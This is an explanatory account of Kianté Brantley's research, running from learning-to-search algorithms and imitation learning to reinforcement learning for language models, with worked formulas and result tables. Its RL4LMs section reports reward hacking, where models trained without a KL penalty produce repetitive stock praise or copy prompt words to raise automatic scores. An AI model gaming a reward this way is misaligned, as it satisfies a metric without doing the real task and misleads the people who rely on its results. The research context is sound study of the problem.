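# Kianté Brantley's research from learning to search to reinforcement learning for language models

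## How text generation came to be treated as a series of decisions

Kianté Brantley is a computer scientist at Harvard University who works on reinforcement learning, imitation learning and natural language processing. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical score and adjusts itself to score higher. In imitation learning, it adjusts itself to match an expert's demonstrations or answers. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), Brantley first worked for seven years at the US Department of Defense, a period that overlapped with his studies at a community college and at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. From 2016 to 2022 he did his PhD at the University of Maryland, College Park, under Hal Daumé III, and wrote his dissertation on keeping an expert in the loop. He then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell with Thorsten Joachims. He joined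 Harvard in July 2024 as an assistant professor and an investigator at the Kempner Institute, the university's centre for the study of natural and artificial intelligence.

Sources describe Brantley's aims in two ways. According to the Kempner Institute's staff profile, *Kianté Brantley*, he addresses "misalignment issues" in systems built on foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks) by studying algorithms that learn from interactive feedback. Harvard SEAS's *SEAS welcomes new faculty in Computer Science, Applied Math* (2024) announced his appointment in the same words. Two Harvard University job notices for his lab, *Fellow* (2026) and *Pre-Doctoral Fellow* (2026), give the aim as "improving the capabilities of foundation models using reinforcement learning", and Brantley likewise writes of their "decision-making capabilities" in *Kianté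 Brantley Bio*. Neither the profile nor the announcement defines misalignment. The closest explanation is in the abstract of a February 2024 talk, in GW Engineering's *Computer Science Colloquium* (2024), where he said he would describe the problems that arise when developers train a system on a fixed dataset and then deploy it in an interactive environment. His listed talks concern learning methods, and he has no known talk or interview on the risks of advanced AI.

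The problem he described in that abstract and the standard remedies for it are older than large language models. The three algorithms that matter most here, SEARN, DAgger and LOLS, appeared between 2009 and 2015, before Brantley began his doctorate. He worked on none of them, but his adviser, Daumé, co-wrote the papers on SEARN and LOLS.

### From tags to tokens

All three algorithms deal with structured prediction, the task of producing an output whose parts depend on one another, such as a translation, a parse tree or a sequence of labels. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with the sentence "John saw Mary", in which a program must label each word with its part of speech. The correct labels are noun, verb, noun. With ten possible parts of speech, there are 1,000 ways to label these three words and 10²⁰ ways to label a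 twenty-word sentence, so the program cannot score every labelling and keep the best.

Efficient methods exist for finding the best output when the score depends only on neighbouring pairs of tags. But Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, point out that for most statistical translation models in use at the time, finding the best output was NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Instead of searching for the best whole output, they proposed learning a good procedure for building an output piece by piece.

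In the tagging example, a state is the sentence plus the tags chosen so far, and an action adds the next tag. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. After three actions the program reaches an end state, compares its tags with the correct ones and receives a loss. Under Hamming loss, which counts the wrong tags, "noun, noun, noun" has a loss of 1. Learning to search means training a policy to make these choices based on the quality of the finished output.

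Text generation fits this mould with hardly any change. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far. The action is the next token, and the next state is the old one with that token on the end. A language model already computes a probability for every possible next token, so it is a policy as it stands. For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens, the model's probability of writing the whole response is a product of its single choices:

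π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Text generation differs from tagging in the number of actions available, since a language model chooses among tens of thousands and a tagger among a few dozen. It also differs in what counts as correct. A request for a polite letter of refusal has many acceptable responses, while a sentence to be tagged has a right answer.

Developers fill the second gap with a reward model, which they train to score outputs, usually using people's comparisons between pairs of outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes the usual sequence as teaching a language model to follow instructions, training a reward model, and then optimising the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

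Some prompts earn high scores almost whatever the model writes, so many algorithms replace the raw score with the advantage, which is how much better an action or a whole response scores than the expected score from the same starting point. A response that scores 7 has an advantage of 1 if the model averages 6 on that prompt, and training makes it more likely. If the average is 8, the advantage is −1 and training makes the response less likely. Developers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of an earlier policy, commonly the model before reinforcement learning. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log π(y | x) − log π_old(y | x) over responses that the new model writes.) Training is on-policy when the current model wrote the outputs it learns from, and off-policy when another model or an older version did.

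### Why copying an expert goes wrong

The simplest way to obtain a policy is to copy an existing one. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) trace this approach to ALVINN, a small neural network from 1988 that learned to drive a vehicle from images. A tagger trained on correctly tagged sentences also copies in this sense, as does a language model in ordinary pretraining, which learns to predict each token from the true text before it.

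Such a learner trains only on states the expert reached. When it runs on its own, its earlier choices become part of its input. If the tagger has called "John" a verb, it must tag "saw" in a state that no correct example contained. This mismatch between the training states and the states the model's own choices lead to is called covariate shift.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the standard bound on the damage. Suppose a task takes T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's choice, averaged over the states that the expert visits, and let J be the expected total cost of a policy. Then

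J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + εT².

At each of T steps, the learner has roughly an ε chance of leaving the expert's path, after which it may make a mistake at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. With an error rate of 0.01 and 20 steps, the upper bound is 20 × 0.01 × 20 = 4 extra mistakes, compared with an expected 0.2 if the steps were independent.

That is an upper bound. Many tasks produce fewer mistakes, but some come close to it. Daumé and colleagues and Ross and colleagues both cite a construction by Matti Kääriäinen with two possible labels, where each label depends on the one before. One wrong label makes the following ones wrong too, until a second error happens to flip them back. At a 1% error rate, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 1.9 expected mistakes in 20 labels and about 29 in 100. As the sequence grows, the share of wrong labels approaches one half, which is no better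 than random guessing.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the learner acts and the expert corrects it. In the first round, the expert performs the task and the learner trains on a record of what the expert did. In each later round, the learner performs the task, the expert gives the correct action for every state the learner reaches, and the learner retrains on the data from all rounds so far. At the end, the designer keeps the policy that does best on validation data. In early rounds, the expert may also take some of the steps, so that a poor early policy does not fill the dataset with states that a better policy would never visit. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on two video games, Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros., and was competitive with the best on a handwriting benchmark.

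For a policy with error rate ε on the states it visits itself, the bound becomes

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε,

which for u = 1 and the same numbers gives 0.2. A good deal hangs on u. It is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Where mistakes are recoverable, u stays small however long the task. Where one wrong turn ruins everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the bound climbs back to 4.

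The meaning of ε has also changed, and 1% error on the states the learner reaches may be harder to achieve than 1% on the expert's. DAgger's full guarantee also includes an extra constant, which could easily exceed 0.2, and it assumes a strongly convex training loss and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. The comparison of 4 with 0.2 therefore shows how errors grow with length but doesn't predict the error on any particular twenty-step task. DAgger also needs an expert who will answer in any state the learner reaches, a demand that Brantley's doctoral work later tried to reduce.

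### SEARN: pricing each choice by where it leads

In its basic form, DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert alike, even though some wrong choices do little harm and others spoil the whole output. SEARN, which Daumé and colleagues had published earlier, measures how much harm each choice does. It starts from a policy that has access to the correct answers in the training data and therefore always picks the best next action.

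1. Run the current policy on each training sentence to the end, and note every state it passes through.
2. At each of those states, take each possible next action in turn.
3. After each action, let the current policy finish the output, and compute the loss of the result.
4. Subtract the smallest of these losses from all of them, so that the best action costs 0 and every other action costs the harm it does.
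5. Train a classifier to choose the cheapest action from a description of the state.
6. Form the next policy by mixing: at every decision it follows the new classifier with a small probability β, and the old policy otherwise.

The roll-in policy writes the first part of an output, and the roll-out policy completes it so that the program can score it. Suppose the roll-in has tagged "John" as a verb, an error that can't be undone. If the roll-out makes no further errors, tagging "saw" as a verb gives a loss of 1, and tagging it as a noun gives a loss of 2. Subtracting the smaller loss from both leaves costs of 0 and 1, so the classifier learns to tag "saw" as a verb even after an earlier mistake, which it can't learn from plain copying.

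The rounds continue until the mixture hardly draws on the policy that sees the answers. The designer then removes that policy, since new sentences arrive without answers. Daumé and colleagues prove that the loss of the final policy is at most

L(starting policy) + 2Tℓ ln T + (1 + ln T)c/T,

where ℓ is the average loss of the classifiers on their priced choices and c is the expected loss of the worst possible output. The proof moves in tiny steps, with β = 1/T³ and 2T³ ln T rounds. For a twenty-word sentence that would mean about 48,000 rounds with β at 1/8,000. Daumé and colleagues consider these values pessimistic, because the proof assumes that each new classifier always disagrees with the old policy, and in practice they tune β on held-out data.

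SEARN works with any loss that a program can compute on a finished output, including losses that are not a sum of per-word losses. This matters for later work on language models because a reward model typically scores a whole response.

### LOLS: improving on a poor teacher

SEARN guarantees that the learned policy will not be much worse than the starting policy. This is useful if the starting policy is optimal, but Chang and colleagues describe a case where it doesn't help. A high-profile website already has a rule-based system that lays out its landing page, and nobody knows the ideal layout. The owner can match the existing system by leaving it alone.

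LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search) trains a learner with the help of a second policy, called the reference. Later work on language models calls this a guide policy, meaning a second model that starts or finishes the learner's outputs during training and need not be perfect. For a sentence of T words, LOLS builds T training examples. For each example, the learner first tags the words up to some position by itself, a step called rolling in. LOLS then tries every possible next tag. For each one, the guide completes the sentence with probability β; otherwise the learner does. A tag's cost is the loss of its completed sentence minus the smallest loss among all the tags tried. LOLS uses these costs to update the classifier before moving to the next sentence. The final policy is drawn at random from the policies of all the rounds.

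The learner does the roll-ins because, if the guide did them, the learner would see only unrealistically good states and never practise recovering from mistakes. The guide and the learner share the roll-outs because a poor guide doing them all would produce the wrong loss estimates. Suppose action a leads to a loss of 1 and action b to a loss of 1.01 when the guide finishes the output. The learner would conclude that a is better, even though b may allow a far lower loss that the guide never reaches. The learner can discover this only by finishing some outputs itself. If it did all the roll-outs, the guide would play no part, leaving a plain reinforcement learning problem, which is much harder.

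The main theorem makes the compromise exact. Let G be the learner's expected loss minus the guide's. Let D be the sum, over the T positions, of what the learner could gain by changing its decision at that position alone; D is never negative. Then

βG + (1 − β)D ≤ Tδ,

where δ measures how far the classifier falls short of the best choices. Take β = 0.5 and suppose that training has brought δ close to zero. With an optimal guide G cannot be negative, so both terms must be small: the learner matches the guide, and no single change would help it much. With a poor guide D may stay large, at 2 for instance, but only if G is −2 or lower, and then the learner has already overtaken its teacher by that amount.

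Chang and colleagues tested this on dependency parsing, in which a program identifies each word's parent, the word it depends on in the sentence. The figures are the percentage of words in newspaper text that the parser attached to the correct parent. In the first three rows, the learner did all the roll-ins. The bad guide chose arbitrary legal moves.

| Who completed the outputs | Optimal guide | Suboptimal guide | Bad guide |
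|---|---|---|---|
| Guide | 90.7 | 87.1 | 75.8 |
| Guide or learner, with equal probability (LOLS) | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| Learner | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| SEARN's own mixture | 84.0 | 81.1 | 63.4 |

The learner-only row does not use the guide, so its spread of 0.7 points is presumably noise, and the difference between 90.7 and 90.5 means little. The jump from 75.8 to 89.4 under a bad guide is much larger than that. Oddly, LOLS with an arbitrary guide still scored about two points higher than the learner alone, which the theorem does not predict.

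Mixing can lower accuracy when the guide is good. In part-of-speech tagging with an optimal guide, LOLS reached 94.1% accuracy, against 95.6% when the guide made every completion. SEARN reached 94.9% on the same task, although Chang and colleagues write that LOLS outperformed it on all tasks. They also prove that an algorithm that changes one decision at a time may need on the order of 2^T updates for T steps, or about a million for twenty, to reach a policy that no single change improves. This is a worst case, and it does not apply to Hamming loss.

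LOLS in this form needs the loss of many alternative outputs for the same input, and a program can compute those losses only if it has the correct answer. A website, for example, sees only how a visitor reacts to the one page it showed. For this setting, Chang and colleagues add a version that usually follows its current policy and occasionally experiments. When it experiments, it picks one position and one action at random, completes the output, observes the loss and multiplies it by K, the number of actions available. Because each action had a 1 in K chance of being picked, multiplying by K makes the estimates correct on average, though they are very noisy when K is large.

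Trying every action once at every position is workable with a few dozen tags. A language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens would need ten million completions to do this for a 200-token response. When Brantley and his co-authors adapted LOLS to language models in 2023, they kept the roll-ins and roll-outs but no longer tried every action.

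## Doctoral work on learning from an expert, 2016 to 2022

If DAgger's expert is a person labelling text, that person must label every word of every training sentence. In the abstract of his dissertation, *Expert-in-the-Loop for Sequential Decisions and Predictions* (2021), Brantley calls access to such an expert "unrealistic" and looks for kinds of help that require less from the expert. An expert might answer a few well-chosen questions, record some demonstrations and give no further help, or set limits on behaviour without saying which actions to take. By 2020 Brantley and his co-authors had published a paper on each approach. Geoffrey Gordon, one of DAgger's authors, later sat on his examining committee, according to the University of Maryland's *PhD Defense* notice.

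### Answers on request

Many labelling tasks have a free but unreliable source of labels, which Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020) call a heuristic in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*. In named entity recognition, for example, a program marks each word as part of the name of a person, organisation, place or other entity, or as none of these. A gazetteer, a list of known names, can supply some of these labels alone. In a sentence about the computer scientist Clarence Ellis working at Bell Labs, the gazetteer finds the organisation but misses Ellis.

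Their algorithm, LEAQI (Learning to Query for Imitation), follows DAgger but turns to the expert last:

1. The current policy tags a sentence by itself.
2. At each word, LEAQI measures the gap z between the scores of the policy's two highest-scoring tags, and seeks a label with probability b/(b + z). With b = 0.5, the value in the experiments, a gap of 0 always triggers a request and a gap of 4.5 does so one time in ten.
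3. If LEAQI seeks a label, a second model, the difference classifier, predicts whether the expert would disagree with the heuristic.
4. If it predicts agreement, the heuristic's tag goes into the training data. If it predicts disagreement, the expert supplies the tag, and the difference classifier gets a new training example.
5. Both models retrain before the next sentence.

The difference classifier can make two kinds of error. If it wrongly predicts disagreement, the expert answers an unnecessary question, and the answer reveals the error. If it wrongly predicts agreement, nobody asks the expert, so the heuristic's wrong tag enters the training data as if it were correct and the error goes undetected. Most words in a sentence aren't part of a name, so a classifier that always predicted agreement would usually be right, but it would miss every case where the heuristic is wrong.

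Computer scientists call this the apple tasting problem, in which a sorter must taste an apple to learn whether it is good, and so learns nothing from those thrown away. The remedy is to taste some apples that look bad. LEAQI adapts an existing rule that does this with probability √((m + 1)/t), where t is the number of apples tasted so far and m is the number of mistakes. After 3 mistakes in 100, LEAQI would still ask the expert in one of every five cases where it predicts agreement. It keeps a separate count for each tag the heuristic gives, and asks more often than the rule requires when that tag is very common.

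The experiments covered three tasks, with heuristics that ranged from patchy to poor.

| Task | Training sentences | Heuristic | Quality of the heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities, English | 14,987 | Gazetteer | 88% of its finds are correct, but it finds only 27% of entities |
| Key phrases, scientific English | 2,809 | Unsupervised ranking model | 20% of its finds are correct, and it finds 44% of phrases |
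| Parts of speech, modern Greek | 1,662 | Wiktionary | Covers 10% of words, with 67% accuracy on those |

The baselines were DAgger and an active version of it, which queries the expert only when the policy is uncertain. Brantley and colleagues also tested both with the heuristic's tag as an extra input. LEAQI made the fewest expert queries on all three tasks. The paper plots the reduction as curves and gives no overall percentage. For key phrases and Greek, LEAQI also made better use of the heuristic than the baselines that took it as an input. On named entities, all the methods scored about the same, and LEAQI learned quickly but stayed slightly behind active DAgger.

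Without apple tasting, which handles the one-sided feedback, LEAQI learned faster on named entities and key phrases but then levelled off at a much lower score, because the heuristic's mistakes had filled the training data. Removing apple tasting made no difference on Greek. When Brantley and colleagues replaced the heuristic with random labels, LEAQI did no worse than active DAgger, so a useless heuristic does little harm.

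The expert in these experiments was a program that looked up the right answer, and its effort was measured by the number of words it labelled. A human annotator would also have to read the sentence, whether the question concerned one word or ten. The theory is thin as well. LEAQI inherits DAgger's guarantee if its classifiers work as intended, but the theory gives no bound on the number of questions. Brantley and colleagues add that predicting disagreement may be as hard as the task itself when there are only two tags, since knowing that the heuristic is wrong then reveals the answer. However, LEAQI did well on the key phrase task, which had only two tags.

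### Demonstrations and nothing more

A recording of an expert player doesn't show how the expert would recover from a novice's mistakes. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020) assume that the learner has such recordings and can practise in the environment, but can't consult the expert again. Wen Sun, then at Microsoft Research, later co-wrote much of Brantley's work on language models.

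Their method, DRIL, trains five policies on the demonstrations, each on a different random resample of the data. In states that the demonstrations cover well, the five learn much the same thing. In states the expert never reached, no data constrains them and they tend to differ. DRIL treats this disagreement as a sign that the learner has strayed. The cost of action a in state s is the variance of the five probabilities:

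C(s, a) = ⅕ Σᵢ (πᵢ(a | s) − π̄(a | s))²,

where π̄ is their average. If all five policies give an action a probability of 0.9, it costs 0. If they give it 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, it costs 0.08. Training alternates between a supervised update, which copies the expert's actions in the demonstrations, and a reinforcement learning update, which lowers the disagreement in the states the learner itself reaches.

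In practice DRIL simplifies the cost to −1 when the variance is within the normal range for the demonstrations (below their 98th percentile) and +1 when it is above. The raw variance is never negative, so a learner can lower its total cost by ending the episode early. *Continuous Mean-Zero Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning (CMZ-DRIL)* (2024) records this failure in CartPole, a simulated balancing task, where a learner with purely negative rewards quickly ran out of bounds. The effect of each ingredient is visible in the game scores of learners that had three demonstrations:

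| Version | Space Invaders | Breakout | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIL | 555.7 | 286.7 | 2033.4 |
| DRIL with the raw variance as cost | 421.8 | 70.9 | 1265.5 |
| DRIL without copying | 102.1 | 78.3 | 538.4 |
| Copying alone | 257.0 | 2.7 | 689.7 |

Brantley and colleagues use a corridor of four states, with a reward only at the far end, to show why the copying term is needed. One step before the end, the demonstrator moves forward 90% of the time and back 10%. Both moves appear in the data, so with enough demonstrations the five policies agree about both. A learner that always steps back there would cycle forever without reward. Its disagreement cost would still be as low as that of a learner that usually moves forward, so only the copying term distinguishes the two.

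The guarantee has the same form as DAgger's, with an extra factor:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + 3uκεT.

Here u is again the most that one recoverable mistake can add to the total cost, and ε measures how close training comes to the lowest achievable cost. The new factor, κ, is the smallest value of α/β over all sets of states that the expert visits often enough and outside which the five policies always disagree. For each set, α is the largest ratio of any policy's visit frequency to the expert's at a state inside the set, and β is the smallest variance outside it. In a three-state problem where plain copying can incur the full εT² penalty, κ is at most about 12, however long the task. With u = 1, the bound is then 36εT, which is lower than εT² when the task is longer than 36 steps.

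DRIL can run without a known κ, but κ is needed to tell whether the bound is meaningful, and Brantley and colleagues calculate it only for that three-state problem. If five networks agree about a state that no demonstration covered, κ can become very large. The proof also assumes that the learner could in principle represent the expert's policy. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, which Sun also co-wrote, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that this assumption often fails in practice, for instance when a robot lacks a human demonstrator's senses or body.

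On six Atari games, with one to twenty demonstrations, DRIL beat copying in most cases and often matched the expert. The main rival method, GAIL, trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's and rewards the learner when the classifier cannot tell them apart. Brantley and colleagues could not get GAIL to work on these games, so its results there are not a very useful comparison. On six simulated control tasks, copying was already strong. DRIL clearly improved on it only for a walking robot with five or fewer demonstrations, and GAIL did somewhat better than DRIL on two of the six tasks. Brantley, Sun and Henaff report on their code page that a normalisation bug made the expert demonstrations score lower than the published results for the same pretrained agents, so matching the expert may have been easier than it sounds.

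Brantley later ran a wider comparison, and its results favoured copying more than DRIL's disagreement penalty. His slides from his time at Cornell, *Expert-In-The-Loop For Sequential Decision-Making And Predictions*, describe tests on 25 control tasks, six tasks with images as input and five text tasks. Plain copying was "a very strong baseline", and alternating it with reinforcement learning improved performance regardless of the algorithm or task. He also notes that researchers often thin out the demonstrations so that copying does worse and a new method has room to improve on it. DRIL remains in use, and *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) keeps its five policies and two-valued reward.

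### Limits in place of actions

An expert may know what must not happen without knowing the right action in each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, that knowledge has to go into the reward, where a safe policy and an unsafe one can score the same. Suppose a rover loses 1 point per step and 100 points per crash. One policy takes 30 steps and never crashes, while another takes 10 steps and crashes one time in five. Both average −30 points. A different crash penalty would separate them, but the designer would have to guess which penalty leads to an acceptable crash rate.

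*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) lets the designer state the acceptable rate directly. At each step the environment returns several measurements, such as whether the rover hit a rock and which square it is on. The designer specifies a set of allowed values for the expected totals of these measurements, with later steps counting slightly less. The set must be convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line between any two of its points. A ceiling on crashes and a maximum distance from some target both meet this requirement.

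Their algorithm, APPROPO, finds a suitable policy through a repeated game. In each round, a constraint-setter chooses a weight for each measurement, and the learner uses any standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train on the single reward these weights produce. The constraint-setter then puts more weight on crashes if the resulting policy crashes too often, or on speed if the rover is safe but too slow. After N rounds, APPROPO returns a mixture of all N policies, which draws one at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end.

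Miryoosefi and colleagues prove that the mixture comes as close to the allowed set as any policy could, apart from errors in the learner and the measurements and a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of rounds. Running four times as many rounds halves that term but doesn't remove the errors. The limit applies to the average, so an equal mixture of a policy that crashes in 35% of episodes and one that crashes in 5% satisfies a 20% ceiling, even though half of its episodes run the dangerous policy. The guarantee covers only the finished mixture, so it doesn't limit crashes during training.

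The experiment used a small grid world in which a Mars rover had to reach the opposite corner without hitting rocks, and 5% of its moves randomly went wrong. The discounted probability of hitting a rock could be at most 0.2, and the reward had to reach a minimum set slightly below the final score of RCPO, an earlier method. After about 8,000 steps of experience, APPROPO met both constraints and did about as well as RCPO. It also met a third constraint, that the rover spread its visits over the upper-right half of the grid. RCPO can't enforce this constraint because it handles only separate maximums and minimums for each measurement. Miryoosefi and colleagues call the comparison preliminary.

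*Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to budgets that hold over all of training, so that the learner can't exceed its limit on a resource while it is still learning. The algorithm is for problems small enough to list every state in a table. Both methods require the expert to choose the measurements instead of supplying actions, and neither constrains a harm that isn't measured.

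### Learning the order in which to write

For text generation, the training sentence itself can act as the expert. It shows which words belong in the output, but a model can write them in a different order. In *Non-Monotonic Sequential Text Generation* (2019), Welleck, Brantley and colleagues trained models to choose that order. To produce "how are you?", a model might write "are" first, then "how" to its left and "?" to its right, and then "you" between "are" and "?". Each word splits the remaining text into a left part and a right part, and an end marker closes a part that needs no more words. A sentence of N tokens takes 2N + 1 actions, so this example, which has four tokens including the question mark, takes nine.

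Any word from the part of the sentence under construction is a correct next action, but an expert that treats all these words as equally good is hard to imitate. Welleck and colleagues therefore multiply the expert's probabilities by the learner's and rescale the results to sum to 1. If two words are valid and the learner gives them 0.6 and 0.2, the new targets are 0.75 and 0.25, and words that don't belong stay at zero. Training starts with the expert's equal probabilities, so that the learner tries many orders, and gradually moves to the adjusted targets. The resulting models tend to make easy choices first, often starting with the full stop.

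The paper's method comes from learning to search. Unlike in LOLS, the expert did all the roll-ins, because this had worked best in preliminary tests.

The learned order did about as well as left-to-right writing at restoring the order of scrambled sentences. It scored 46.0 against 46.3 on BLEU, which measures the overlap of short word sequences with a reference text, and reproduced 21.2% of sentences exactly against 20.8%. It did far better at completing a sentence around three given words, with 44.7 BLEU against 14.3, though left-to-right models are not built for that task. It did worse at translating German into English, with 24.6 BLEU against 28.0. Welleck and colleagues argue that BLEU favours left-to-right models, and the gap was indeed smaller on three other measures, but left-to-right writing led on all four.

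A free choice of order also makes it impractical to calculate the probability that a model produces a given sentence. A sentence of twelve different words can come from 208,012 different trees, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those trees. In a left-to-right model, the sentence's probability is just the product of the probabilities of each choice, and quantities such as the KL penalty depend on that product.

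## Training language models with rewards and a guide, 2022 to 2024

By 2022 pretrained language models wrote fluent text, but they had learned only to predict the next token, not to write what a reader wants. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?* (2022), by Ramamurthy, Brantley, Sifa and colleagues, examines whether reinforcement learning is a practical way to align language models with human preferences. Many researchers doubted it was, because reinforcement learning was less stable than supervised training and had no common benchmark for text. In most of the paper's experiments, an automatic score, such as a classifier's estimate of how positive a film review is, stood in for human judgement.

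### A library, a benchmark and a shorter list of tokens

RL4LMs is an open-source library for combining a language model, a reward function and a training algorithm. GRUE, the benchmark built on it, has six tasks: continuing a film review positively, writing a sentence that uses given words, summarising news, describing table cells, translating, and answering questions about stories. The results also include a seventh task, dialogue. Each task comes with reward functions, and the final test uses several measures of task success and fluency, so that inflating one measure is not enough to score well.

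The standard algorithm at the time was PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The model writes responses, and a second network, the critic, predicts the expected score from each prefix. PPO then raises or lowers each token's probability according to its advantage. It keeps each update small by clipping the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, here to between 0.8 and 1.2. For example, if a token with a positive advantage had an old probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 does not improve the training objective any further.

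Ramamurthy and colleagues suspected that PPO was unstable on text because there are so many possible actions, about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2. Their algorithm, NLPO (natural language policy optimisation), adds a mask to PPO. NLPO keeps a slightly older copy of the model, which it refreshes every few updates. At each position it takes the copy's most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to more than 0.9, and bars the learner from choosing any other. If the copy gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, only the first three remain. Unlike the KL penalty, which ties the learner to the original model, the mask ties it to a recent version already partly trained on the task.

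### Higher scores and worse reviews

In the film review task, GPT-2 read up to 64 tokens of a review and wrote 48 more. For each method, three people rated each of 100 continuations for coherence and positivity. Perplexity measures fluency, and lower is better.

| Training | Classifier's sentiment score | Perplexity | Rated coherence | Rated positivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 | 3.60 | 3.10 |
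| Supervised | 0.539 | 35.5 | 3.51 | 3.43 |
| PPO | 0.602 | 33.8 | 3.46 | 3.58 |
| NLPO | 0.611 | 33.8 | 3.49 | 3.61 |
| Supervised, then NLPO | 0.620 | 34.8 | 3.48 | 3.73 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 3.16 | 4.36 |
| NLPO without KL penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 | 3.16 | 4.41 |

Without the KL penalty, both algorithms reached by far the highest sentiment scores and the lowest coherence. The models had learned to write stock praise regardless of the prompt, and one continuation of a review of Ingmar Bergman's *Shame* recommends "these movies" three times in a row. The raters agreed that these texts were very positive, so the classifier had measured sentiment correctly, but the reward left out other qualities people want from a review, such as coherence.

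Something similar happened on CommonGen, the task of writing a sentence that uses given words. Models without supervised training learned to repeat the words in the prompt, and some reward hacking persisted even after the researchers added a penalty for copying. When the base model is bad at the task, the KL penalty can even do harm by pulling the learner towards nonsense. Supervised training before reinforcement learning largely solved the problem.

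Reinforcement learning outperformed supervised training mainly when the two were combined, although the abstract describes it as generally better. By automatic measures, reinforcement learning alone won on two of seven tasks, reviews and dialogue, while supervised training followed by reinforcement learning beat supervised training alone on six. Human raters judged five of the tasks and confirmed the combination's advantage on three. Ramamurthy and colleagues suspect that some models scored higher on the metrics without writing better.

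NLPO's lead over PPO was small. On reviews, its 0.009 lead in sentiment was within the variation between training runs, and on CommonGen's official test the best PPO model scored slightly higher than the best NLPO model. The results showed more clearly that PPO could outperform imitation with less data. PPO with a classifier trained on 2,000 labelled reviews reached a sentiment score of 0.598, against 0.539 for a model trained to imitate 10,000 positive reviews.

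One experiment bears on whether it helps to treat text as a series of decisions. Normally the algorithms discounted the final reward by 5% per token, so the first of 48 tokens received about 9% of it. Without discounting, which Ramamurthy and colleagues equate with treating the whole response as one action, perplexity rose from 33.5 to 41.0 for PPO and from 32.7 to 43.7 for NLPO, with little change in sentiment. But discounting also weakens the reward relative to the KL penalty, and that alone could keep early tokens closer to ordinary text. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from any benefit of treating text as a series of decisions.

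The models had 117 million and 220 million parameters, tiny by later standards, so the rankings are mostly of historical interest.

### Two models write one text

PPO was designed for general reinforcement learning problems and doesn't use two convenient properties of text. First, the result of appending a token is known, so "my" followed by "food" always gives "my food". Second, while a robot can't go back to the moment before it dropped a cup, a language model can restart generation from any prefix, because it only needs to read the prefix as input.

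In *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, Chang, Brantley and colleagues (2023) use both properties to bring learning to search into language model training, in a framework they call reinforcement learning with guided feedback. Brantley was joint first author with Jonathan Chang (not the Kai-Wei Chang of the LOLS paper). One policy rolls in by writing a full response, the program cuts it at a random point, and a policy completes the text from there. A reward function scores the result. LOLS tried every action, but this program follows only the tokens the policies sample. A value network trained on many completions estimates whether each token was better than expected.

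The four algorithms differ in which policy does each part.

| Algorithm | Roll-in | Roll-out |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Learner | Learner |
| PPO++ | Guide with probability β, otherwise learner | Learner |
| AggreVaTeD | Mixture of learner and guide | Guide |
| D²LOLS | As AggreVaTeD, later as PPO++ | Guide, later learner |

Suppose the task is to summarise a post by a woman whose flatmate keeps eating her food and who wants to bring it up without starting an argument.

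Under PPO, the learner writes the whole summary. The summary might begin "My flatmate and I have lived together for two years" and run out of space before it reaches the problem. The reward model gives that summary a low score, and PPO makes similar ones less likely. If the learner rarely opens with the problem, it gets little training in finishing a summary that does.

PPO++ can give the learner that practice. For example, the guide writes a summary, the program cuts it after "Flatmate keeps eating my food", and the learner continues with "and I want to bring it up without a row". If the result scores higher than the value network predicted, the learner becomes more likely to write that continuation.

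In AggreVaTeD, the learner might write "My flatmate" and then choose "eats". The guide then finishes the summary, which scores 6.5. If the guide's summaries starting from "My flatmate" score 5.5 on average, "eats" has an advantage of 1. If the learner had instead chosen "and" and the finished summary had scored only 5, the advantage would be −0.5. This teaches the learner which tokens lead to higher scores when the guide finishes the summary.

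D²LOLS runs AggreVaTeD, then switches to PPO++. It switched after 20 of 100 training rounds on film reviews and after 200 of 500 on CommonGen. In the example, the learner would first discover that "eats" is a promising choice, and later practise finishing the sentence on its own.

This timetable replaces the mixing in LOLS, where the guide and the learner shared the roll-outs throughout. Mixing can fail when the two disagree, and more training data doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose token a has an advantage of 2 when the guide finishes the text and −2 when the learner does, token b has −2 and 2, and token c has 0.5 in both cases. With equal weights, a and b average 0 and c averages 0.5, so the learner settles on c, although a is better when the guide finishes and b is better when the learner does.

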